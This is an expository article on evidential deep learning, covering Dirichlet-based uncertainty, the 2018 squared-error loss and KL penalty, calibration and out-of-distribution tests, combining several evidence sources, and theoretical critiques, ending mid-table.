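# Evidential deep learning: how it estimates uncertainty and where it fails when several pieces of evidence must be combined

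## Class probabilities, confidence and the problem of several sources

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network to classify an input and measure how much evidence supports the classification in a single run. The network does this by outputting the parameters of a distribution over the class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs only one probability per class. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, link the demand for such estimates to autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and military uses, where a confident mistake can do serious harm.

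Researchers also apply the method to questions that involve several inputs, such as two photographs of one object or a set of documents about one company, with mixed results. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Alege, 2026) reported very poor results for two evidential networks on such tasks. Failures like this may come from the method's assumptions or from how a network was trained and coded. Telling which requires some background, starting with what an ordinary classifier outputs.

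### Two meanings of 50/50

A neural network classifier ends in one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the K scores z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability usually serves as the network's confidence. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also makes them depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, because the common factor exp(10) cancels. The output therefore can't represent an overall level of support.

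When a two-class network outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities alone don't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. A fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process itself and no amount of data removes it. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail also gives each answer a probability of 0.5, but could settle the matter with a dictionary. Uncertainty like this, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data would remove, is epistemic.

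The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may not matter to someone who must bet at once, since a probability of 50% leads to the same bet either way. It matters when they can wait, pass the case to a person or collect more data, because these steps can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A softmax output can hide this uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class network whose score, extrapolated to a point far from all the training data, becomes a softmax probability of 1, although nothing the network has learned justifies that figure.

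The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than the coin example suggests, because it depends on the inputs the network has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The second feature removes uncertainty that looked irreducible, and another document or sensor provides the same kind of additional input.

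Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data of the right kind would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case that shows why the kind of data matters. Every training example comes from one region, where labels are coin flips, but the question concerns another region, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden bit and the label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It stays at one bit however many training examples arrive, because none of them bears on the hidden bit. A single label from the second region reduces it to zero.

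Even with that repair, researchers disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) describes a case in which only two models remain plausible, and they make contradictory predictions with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then maximal if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of models still plausible. A third definition ties it to how well the training data supports the prediction, and evidential deep learning is closest to this one.

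### Counts and the Dirichlet distribution

A classifier can distinguish the coin from the Swahili word by outputting a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is easiest to understand in terms of counts.

Take a bag of red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Before the first draw every proportion is equally plausible, and the Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1) expresses that. Each red ball adds 1 to the first parameter and each blue ball adds 1 to the second, with every ball going back into the bag. One ball of each colour gives (2, 2), and 199 of each give (200, 200). The expected share of red is α_1/S, where the strength S is the sum of the parameters, so it comes to one half in both cases. The spread is another matter. For two classes with expected share m,

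variance = m(1 − m) / (S + 1)

which makes the standard deviation 0.22 for (2, 2) and 0.025 for (200, 200). The first distribution puts 95% of its weight on shares between about 0.09 and 0.91, the second between about 0.45 and 0.55. A softmax output would be 0.5 and 0.5 for either bag.

With K classes there are K parameters α_1, …, α_K, all positive. The density at a set of probabilities (p_1, …, p_K) is proportional to p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1), and the expected probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. A larger S again makes the distribution more concentrated.

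The starting value of 1 per class matters when counts are low. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) works out what happens without it. If the counts start from zero and the first ball drawn is red, the expected share of red is 1 with a variance of 0, which means complete certainty after a single draw. Starting from 1 gives an expected share of two thirds. This pulls the estimate towards one half, but the effect fades as observations accumulate.

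An evidential network has no draws from a bag to count, so the Dirichlet parameters it outputs for a photograph resemble counts only to the extent that its training made them do so.

### What the alternatives cost

The better-known ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty all compare several versions of a network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Where the networks disagree, the data does not settle the answer. Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and their method keeps it on at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. The average of these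 outputs is the prediction, and their variation is the measure of uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network holds a probability distribution over its weights. Exact calculation is infeasible for such a network, and Gal and Ghahramani note that the usual approximations double the number of parameters.

Reading each document separately multiplies the number of forward passes, so an ensemble of five models needs 25 passes to answer one question from five documents. Monte Carlo dropout can run its passes in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the computation. Gao and colleagues describe this overhead as the main obstacle to wider industrial use and the reason a single-pass method is attractive.

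Methods that need more computation, such as ensembles, are themselves imperfect benchmarks for single-pass methods. Young proves that if training drives all the networks in an ensemble to the same function, their disagreement can shrink to zero while the real epistemic uncertainty stays the same. When the networks only fit one fixed dataset, their disagreement far from the data can reflect little more than the scale of their random starting weights.

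### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers test estimates indirectly. One test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the idea into one number. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin m weighted by its size n_m:

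ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

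Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image networks were underconfident on familiar data. One of these, ConvNeXt, correctly classified 86.2% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer correctly classified 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038. Dividing all of ConvNeXt's logits by one well-chosen constant was enough to reduce its ECE to 0.016.

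A low ECE also does not make a classifier useful. If 60% of companies comply with the tax rules, a constant predictor that answers "compliant" with confidence 0.6 for every company has an ECE of zero, but it cannot tell compliant companies from non-compliant ones. ECE therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

The other common test is out-of-distribution detection. A network trained on cats and dogs still outputs a prediction when given a photograph of a lorry, but its uncertainty should be higher than for a cat. Researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If two cats get uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4 and two lorries get 0.3 and 0.8, the lorry ranks higher in three of the four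 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Good calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee that a method will show more uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial two-class data with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on familiar inputs, but none of the four neural-network methods, including an evidential one, reliably showed more uncertainty far from the training data. The benefit of extra computation also depends on the task. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), an ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network at flagging very unfamiliar images, but the single network was highly competitive at identifying its own likely mistakes.

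### Five documents about one company

All these examples have one input and one answer. Alege starts with a question that no single input is enough to answer, which is how well Company X complies with the tax rules. The company's file contains five documents, each with a credibility score between 0 and 1.

| Document | Credibility |
|---|---|
| Taxes filed on time | 0.95 |
| Audit with minor discrepancies | 0.78 |
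| Report of compliance problems in the industry | 0.42 |
| Record of strong internal controls | 0.88 |
| Violations three years ago | 0.65 |

Alege calls each document a piece of "evidence", as a lawyer would. In evidential deep learning, the same word means a number that the network outputs in support of one class. Work that feeds documents to an evidential network involves both meanings, so this report calls the number an *evidence value* and calls an input item, such as a document, an image or a sensor reading, a *source* (many papers write "view" or "modality"). The credibility scores in the table come with the documents and describe how far to trust them, so they are neither sources nor evidence values.

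The punctual filing and the internal controls in the file agree, and if they are independent, together they justify more confidence than either does alone. The audit and the old violations support the opposite conclusion. Gao and colleagues distinguish vacuity, which is uncertainty from a lack of information, from dissonance, which is uncertainty from conflicting information. An empty file and a thick, contradictory one could both lead to a 50/50 estimate, and an auditor would want to know which one produced it.

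Repetition is harder to notice. Suppose "compliant" and "not compliant" start out equally likely, and two sources each justify a probability of 0.8 for "compliant". If the sources are independent given the true class, together they justify 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.94. If the second is a copy of the first, the correct probability is still 0.8. A formula that receives only the two outputs cannot be right in both cases, because the outputs are the same.

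The sources also vary in reliability. The industry report has a reliability score of only 0.42, and it concerns the industry more than the company. This example includes the scores, but in other cases a system may have to learn them or work without them, and an important document may be missing.

Sometimes an answer follows only from several sources together. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) collected 185,445 claims for checking against Wikipedia. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives that county as the most populous, but neither page supports the claim alone. Of all the claims, 16.82% required a combination of several sentences and 12.15% required sentences from several pages. "Supported" is then a group label, which is true of the pages together and need not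 follow from any one of them. The same situation could arise for Company X if its tax return declares revenue of 10 million and its bank statement shows deposits of 14 million.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, write these relations as an equation. The information that two sources carry about the answer is R + U_1 + U_2 + S_joint, where R is the part they share, U_1 is the part only the first carries, U_2 is the part only the second carries, and S_joint is the part that exists only when they are combined. The first source alone provides R + U_1, and the second alone provides R + U_2.

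Early combination merges the sources before the network predicts. *MILES* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this, one that joins the raw features into a single input and one that joins representations from inside the network and trains everything together. Late combination makes a separate prediction from each source, then merges the predictions with a formula. *Confidence Falls Short* (2026) also lists hybrids, which let the sources interact at several layers of the network.

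Late and early combination each have a weakness. Yang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of examples with known proportions of shared, unique and joint information. Late combination lost accuracy sharply when most of the information was joint. In the example of the tax return and the bank statement, if the network outputs 0.5 for each document alone, whatever figure it contains, no formula can detect a mismatch between the figures from those two outputs. Early combination did worse than the alternatives on a mixture of half unique and half shared information. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the source that is easiest to learn from, which can dominate training until the network makes little use of the others.

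Late combination still has practical advantages. A missing document drops out of the formula, and an auditor can trace how much each of the others contributed. But the formula can use only what the separate outputs contain. Suppose one source is a blank page and another is a long audit that found as much in the company's favour as against it. Softmax classifiers could output class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for each source, and the formula would have to treat them alike. With Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) for the page and (200, 200) for the audit, the formula can give the page no weight and the audit a lot.

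## The 2018 evidential network: from an input to a Dirichlet distribution

To distinguish the blank page from the audit, a network must produce Dirichlet parameters from the input alone. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) achieved this in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by changing the last step of an ordinary classifier and its loss function. The earlier layers, which process the image or text, stay the same.

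### From raw scores to an uncertainty mass

The network still ends in one raw score per class, which can be negative. Counts can't be negative, so an evidential network replaces softmax with an activation function whose output is never below zero. That output is the evidence value e_k, the amount of support for class k. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero. The rest is arithmetic:

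α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

b_k = e_k / S

u = K / S

p_k = α_k / S

The added 1 is each class's starting value from the bag of balls, and S is the strength of the Dirichlet distribution. The belief b_k is the share of S that supports class k. The uncertainty mass u is the share that supports no class in particular, and the beliefs and u add up to one. The predicted probability p_k is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution for class k.

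Suppose a photograph produces evidence values of 8 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry".

| Class | Evidence value e_k | α_k | Belief b_k | Probability p_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 9 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Total | 9 | S = 12 | 0.750 | 1 |

The uncertainty mass u is 3/12, or 0.25. Each class's probability is its belief plus an equal share of u, so the probability of "cat" is 0.667 + 0.25/3 = 0.75. With no evidence, u would be 1 and each class would have a probability of one third. Doubling every evidence value, to 16, 2 and 0, reduces u to 0.14 and raises the probability of "cat" to 0.81.

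Evidence values of 3, 3 and 3 also give S = 12 and u = 0.25, although the three classes are then equally likely. The uncertainty mass depends only on the total evidence, so it doesn't show whether the evidence favors one class.

Sensoy and colleagues call u the epistemic uncertainty of the classification. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, call it distributional uncertainty because, on their account, it reflects only the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for the given input. A full Bayesian treatment would also include uncertainty about the network's weights, but an evidential network has a single fixed set of weights.

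### The choice of activation function

Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. In an example from *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024), scores of 5, 3 and 2 lead to the same probabilities as 0, −2 and −3. Later evidential networks mostly replace ReLU with either softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), or the exponential function, exp(z). The table applies each function to both sets of scores.

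| Activation | Scores 5, 3, 2: top probability | u | Scores 0, −2, −3: top probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.84 | none | 0.84 | none |
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Softplus | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Exponential | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

All three evidential versions separate the two cases, but they give different amounts of uncertainty. Training would adjust the scores to suit each function, so the gaps between trained networks may be smaller. Even so, the activation function affects the scale of the evidence values, and the theory doesn't determine which function to use.

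Chen and colleagues consider this way of turning scores into probabilities the only essential part of the method. When they replaced softmax with it in ordinary loss functions, out-of-distribution detection improved by more than 4%. They favour softplus because it grows more slowly than the exponential and so preserves more of the information in the size of the scores. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison in which the exponential did best and ReLU worst, for reasons related to stalled training.

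### The link to subjective logic

The formulas for belief and uncertainty come from subjective logic, Jøsang's system for reasoning with opinions that can include "I do not know". Its ancestor, Dempster–Shafer theory, assigns belief to sets of possible answers as well as to single ones. Belief assigned to the set of all answers expresses ignorance. Subjective logic adds a base rate a_k, the probability that class k would have before any evidence arrives. An opinion then consists of the beliefs, the uncertainty mass and the base rates, and it leads to the probability

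P_k = b_k + a_k × u

As the evidence shrinks, u grows and the probabilities return to the base rates. Dempster–Shafer theory has no such flexible prior, which Gao and colleagues identify as the main difference between the two.

Every opinion with some uncertainty corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, once the base rates and a number W, the prior weight, are fixed:

α_k = W × b_k / u + W × a_k

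Sensoy and colleagues give every class a base rate of 1/K and set W to K, the number of classes. This makes the second term 1 and the first term the evidence value. For "cat" the equation gives 3 × 0.667 / 0.25 + 1 = 9, as in the table. Their ten-class example starts from an opinion, in which a belief of 0.8 in the first class leaves u = 0.2. The strength is therefore 10/0.2 = 50, the evidence value is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the Dirichlet parameters are 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the others.

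Subjective logic doesn't require W to equal the number of classes, and Chen and colleagues show that setting it that way can give strange results. With 100 classes, an evidence value of 100 for one class and 0 for the other 99 gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5, even though all the evidence favours it. Liu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Jøsang and others to use a small constant such as 2. With W set to 2, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.98.

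When the prior weight W is 0, the probabilities depend only on the proportions of the evidence values. A larger W makes the size of those values matter more. Chen and colleagues tune W for each task, whereas Liu and colleagues let it move from K towards a constant as the evidence for an input grows. The base rates are also a choice. Liu and colleagues mention a medical network that sets them to the label frequencies, so that an input with no evidence gets the most common diagnosis as its best guess.

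### The expected squared error

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses for comparing a whole Dirichlet distribution with a single correct label. If y is the correct class, the first loss is log S − log α_y, the negative log of the predicted probability of that class. The second is the cross-entropy averaged over class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. It equals ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function, which is similar to the logarithm. The third averages the squared error in the same way. They chose the third because, in their experiments, the other two produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

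Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average squared error splits into two terms per class, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

loss = Σ_k [ (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1) ]

The error term is small when the probabilities are close to the label, and the variance term is small when the distribution is concentrated, which requires a large S. If the photograph shows a cat, the error term is 0.097 and the variance term is 0.031, for a total of 0.13.

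Sensoy and colleagues prove three properties of this loss for a single example. The error term for each class is larger than its variance term, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. Adding evidence for the correct class lowers the total error term, as does removing evidence from the wrong class that has the most.

The loss for a wrong prediction therefore increases with the evidence behind it. The next table gives the squared-error loss for three possible outputs and the additional penalty in the full loss.

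| Evidence values (cat, dog, lorry) | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "dog" | Penalty if "cat" | Penalty if "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.13 | 1.29 | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| 16, 2, 0 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

When an image shows a dog that looks like a cat, an output with no evidence gives a lower loss than a confident mistake. But when it shows a typical cat, more evidence for the cat class always lowers the loss, however much there already is. Chen and colleagues remove the variance term because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, which they argue encourages overconfidence. However, the error term also encourages ever more evidence, because p_k reaches 1 only with infinite evidence.

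### The penalty on evidence for wrong classes

The three proofs assume that the evidence values of one example can change freely. In a real network, all examples share the same weights, so a change that helps one can harm another. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that has learned to treat a large loop in a handwritten digit as evidence for 0. A 6 can contain the same loop. If the training data has few such sixes, reducing the evidence for that pattern may increase the loss on the zeros more than it reduces the loss on the sixes, in which case some misleading evidence remains.

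They therefore add a penalty. It takes the Dirichlet parameters, resets the correct class to 1 and measures how far the result is from (1, 1, …, 1), the distribution for no evidence. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With α̃ for the altered parameters and S̃ for their sum, it equals

KL = log Γ(S̃) − log Γ(K) − Σ_k log Γ(α̃_k) + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1) × [ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃)]

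where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. For the photograph with the label "cat", α̃ is (1, 2, 1) and the penalty is log 3 − 5/6, or about 0.27. It comes entirely from the single unit of evidence for "dog". Evidence for the correct class carries no penalty.

The penalty enters the loss gradually. Its weight in training epoch t, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, is

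λ_t = min(1, t/10)

so it reaches full strength at epoch 10. At full strength from the start, it could push examples that the network still misclassifies to zero evidence before the network had a chance to learn them.

Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero when the network can't classify an example correctly. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the formula penalises evidence for wrong classes on every training example, including those the network gets right. If a badly written 3 resembles an 8, a network could reasonably assign some evidence to both.

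Chen and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reduced the average evidence for wrong classes from 49.13 to 1.74, and the average for the correct class from 1,122.65 to 282.85. The correct class's share of the evidence rose from 95.81% to 99.39%, which they interpret as greater overconfidence. On unfamiliar images, the average total evidence fell from 470.99 to 28.95, but with ten classes that still gives an uncertainty mass of only 0.26. The out-of-distribution detection score fell slightly, from 84.50 to 82.32. They still see some value in the penalty because it helped on noisy test data, probably by keeping all the outputs small.

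Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, raise a more basic objection. The penalty removes evidence wherever classes overlap, so it mixes aleatoric uncertainty into a number that should measure epistemic uncertainty. A small calculation makes the point concrete. Take two classes and an input whose label really is a coin flip, with unlimited training examples of it. Nothing remains to be learned, so the ideal output has plenty of evidence for both classes and u close to zero. If both classes have the same evidence value e, the average loss with penalty weight λ is

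0.5 + 0.5/(3 + 2e) + λ × [log(1 + e) − e/(1 + e)]

Without the penalty, the loss falls as e grows, so minimising it increases the evidence without limit and u goes to zero, as it should. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at e ≈ 0.12, where u is about 0.89. Minimising it then makes the network almost completely uncertain about an input, even with unlimited training data on that input.

None of these terms compares u with a correct value, because no dataset records how uncertain the network should be about each input. The network learns evidence values that reduce a loss on labels, and the uncertainty mass follows from those values. Prior Networks, a related method that Davies and colleagues compare with the 2018 method, do have a target for uncertainty. Their training data includes a second set of unfamiliar inputs, and the loss pulls the Dirichlet distribution for those inputs towards the flat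 one. The 2018 method trains only on familiar inputs, so it has to produce high uncertainty on unfamiliar ones without having trained on any.

### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using a small image network called LeNet. For CIFAR-10, they trained on only five classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and kept the other five as unfamiliar inputs. They compared the method with an ordinary softmax network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and three Bayesian networks (FFGU, FFLU and MNFG).

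| Method | Accuracy on five CIFAR-10 classes (%) | Accuracy on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84 | 99.5 |
| MNFG | 84 | 99.3 |
| Evidential network | 83 | 99.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 79 | 99.3 |
| FFGU | 78 | 99.1 |
| FFLU | 77 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary softmax network | 76 | 99.4 |

The new output layer and loss reduced accuracy little or not at all, even though the table counts an output with no evidence as a mistake. When the evidential network could abstain on images with u above a threshold, its accuracy on the remaining images rose, reaching 100% at strict enough thresholds.

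The most vivid demonstration used a rotated handwritten 1. The softmax network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees of rotation and as a 5 between about 110 and 130 degrees, with high confidence throughout. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Sensoy's *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* provides a notebook that runs the MNIST demonstration with little computing power.

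To test the networks on unfamiliar inputs, Sensoy and colleagues gave those trained on digits images of letters from the notMNIST dataset, and gave those trained on the five CIFAR-10 classes images of aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. No prediction could be right, so the ideal output was equal probabilities for all classes. They used entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, to measure how close each method came to this ideal. For ten classes, the maximum entropy is log 10, or about 2.30. They published curves rather than single scores, and on both datasets the evidential network's entropies were clearly the closest to the maximum.

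The last test used adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the network's loss. On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout kept the highest accuracy under these attacks but was confident in its mistakes. The evidential network lost more accuracy, but its wrong predictions had high entropy. The comparison omits the deep ensemble, whose training already included adversarial examples.

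These results were strong for a method that needs one forward pass, but only the rotated digit and the abstention test used the uncertainty mass, u, directly. In the other uncertainty tests, Sensoy and colleagues used entropy so that they could treat all methods alike. Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it can be high even when u is low. For example, ten classes with an evidence value of 200 each have the maximum entropy but an uncertainty mass of 0.005. No experiment measured calibration, and each prediction came from a single image.

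### The method in a 2026 library

Researchers can now use the probly library to convert an existing classifier into an evidential one and obtain an uncertainty estimate from one forward pass, as described in the documentation for its *Evidential Classification Transformation*. In their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used the squared-error loss and penalty from the original, but several of their other settings differed.

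| Setting | 2018 paper | probly on CIFAR-10 | probly on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
| Activation | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential |
| Final penalty weight | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Epochs until final weight | 10 | 100 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty takes 100 of the 200 training epochs to reach full strength. On ImageNet, the network starts from weights pretrained on the same dataset and trains for only 20 more epochs. Hofman and colleagues use K/S as the epistemic uncertainty of each prediction and the entropy of the mean probabilities as its total uncertainty.

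The exponential function is practical when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so the prior alone contributes 1,000 to S. A probability of 0.9 for one class then requires an evidence value of about 8,990, even with no evidence for any other class. ReLU would need a raw score just as large, but the exponential needs only about 9.1. The exponential's disadvantage is that it never outputs zero. If all raw scores are 0, every evidence value is 1 and u is 0.5, whatever the number of classes. An uncertainty mass near 1 requires clearly negative scores for every class.

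The penalty weight λ matters even more. In the coin-flip calculation, reducing λ from 1 to the 0.01 used on ImageNet raises the best evidence value from 0.12 to about 24 and lowers u from 0.89 to 0.04, even though the data and the true uncertainty have not changed. Liu and colleagues give λ a Bayesian interpretation, in which 1/λ sets how much weight each observation gets relative to the prior, but developers usually choose λ by what works.

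With these settings, the evidential network was worse than an ordinary one at detecting very unfamiliar images, so the 2018 advantage on small networks did not carry over to this benchmark. The evidential network's AUROC was 0.890 against 0.912 on CIFAR-10, and 0.743 against 0.779 on ImageNet.

Implementations also differ in the loss. The probly code includes all three candidate losses from 2018. Davies and colleagues trained with the logarithmic loss and describe it as the original paper's main choice, but that paper preferred the squared error. When a study includes "evidential deep learning" as a baseline, readers can't tell from the name which activation function, loss or penalty schedule it used, and each of these can change the resulting uncertainty.

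### Four assumptions

Some features remain the same across these versions, or nearly so. They are the assumptions to test when an evidential network fails.

1. Each input has one label of its own. The loss is a sum over single inputs, each with its own correct class. It contains no term for a label that describes several sources together, so anyone with such data must decide how to attach the label to the separate inputs.

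2. Evidence values behave like counts. Gao and colleagues interpret e_k as the number of times that class k was observed, and Liu and colleagues call the values pseudo-counts that depend on the input. If this holds, an evidence value of 8 means the same amount of support in every input, and values from independent sources can be added. Whether a trained network's values really have this meaning is an empirical matter.

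3. The prior is 1 per class. This gives every class the same base rate and makes the total prior weight equal to the number of classes. A task with two classes and a task with 1,000 therefore start from very different amounts of prior weight, and a combination rule has to avoid counting the prior once for every source.

4. Low evidence far from the training data emerges from training. The loss applies only to training inputs, and the standard method includes no unfamiliar ones. Low evidence for a letter or a lorry therefore depends on how the network extrapolates, which the loss does not directly control.

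## Tests of whether the output measures what the network does not know

If evidence values behave like counts of observations, a network trained on 50,000 photographs should output larger values for a familiar kind of image than one trained on 500, and its uncertainty mass should shrink towards zero as the training set grows. For the usual evidential losses, theory and experiment both indicate that this doesn't happen, even for single inputs, where there is no evidence to combine.

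### What a label can teach

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) distinguishes three levels. The bottom level consists of the labels. The middle level consists of the class probabilities for an input, such as a 0.7 chance of heads. The top level is a distribution over class probabilities, which a network could use to represent its uncertainty about the 0.7.

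An ordinary classifier learns class probabilities because each label is a draw from them. To learn a distribution over class probabilities in the same way, a network would need draws of different sets of them for the same input. Such draws can't exist, because each input has only one true set of class probabilities.

An evidential loss has to score a predicted distribution over class probabilities against an observed class label. Sensoy and colleagues did this by averaging the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex, so by Jensen's inequality their average over a spread-out distribution is never lower than the loss at its mean. Minimising this average therefore favours a concentrated distribution.

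In the bag of balls example, the right parameters after one red and one blue draw are (2, 2). Averaged over those draws, the squared-error loss without the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5/(S + 1), which is 0.6 for (2, 2) and 0.501 for (200, 200). The average loss doesn't depend on the number of draws, so these values are the same after 199 draws of each colour, when (200, 200) is right. In both cases the loss is lower for (200, 200), and it would be lower still for larger equal parameters. Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that, without a penalty, the distribution that minimizes the loss puts all its weight on a single point, whatever the sample size.

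In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether another loss could be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when a forecaster reports their true belief. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities, but they concluded that no loss computed from labels seems to be strictly proper for distributions over probabilities.

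Suppose one forecaster's belief about a coin's chance of heads is Beta(2, 2) and another's is Beta(200, 200). These beliefs differ only in their spread, and the probability of heads on a flip depends only on the mean, so both forecasters expect heads half the time. For any report, both therefore expect the same loss, which is half the loss for heads plus half the loss for tails. The report that is best for one is also best for the other, so no loss can make the true belief the only best report for both.

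Bengs and colleagues infer that a network can't learn its epistemic uncertainty from labels alone. It needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the network outputs.

### The penalty weight sets the strength

In evidential training, the penalty for departing from the flat distribution acts as the prior. It stops the strength S from growing without limit, and its weight λ determines where the growth stops. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that several methods with different motivations, including Belief Matching, Posterior Networks and the later version of Prior Networks, minimise the same kind of objective. They then derived the distribution that minimises it, which gives the exact point where S stops growing.

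The derivation is short for the cross-entropy loss. Let η_k be the true probability of class k for some input, and let Q be the network's Dirichlet distribution. Averaged over labels and divided by λ, the loss with its penalty is

E_Q[ −Σ_k (η_k/λ) log p_k ] + KL(Q ‖ flat)

Both terms are averages of logarithms under Q, so they merge into a single divergence plus a constant:

KL(Q ‖ Q*) + constant, where the density of Q* is proportional to p_1^(η_1/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ)

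This is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_k = 1 + η_k/λ. The divergence is zero only when Q equals Q*, and the true probabilities η_k add up to one, so the network's target has

S = K + 1/λ and u = K / (K + 1/λ)

Neither formula includes the size of the training set. With ten classes and a photograph that certainly shows a cat, the target depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Total evidence | S | u | Probability of "cat" |
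|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
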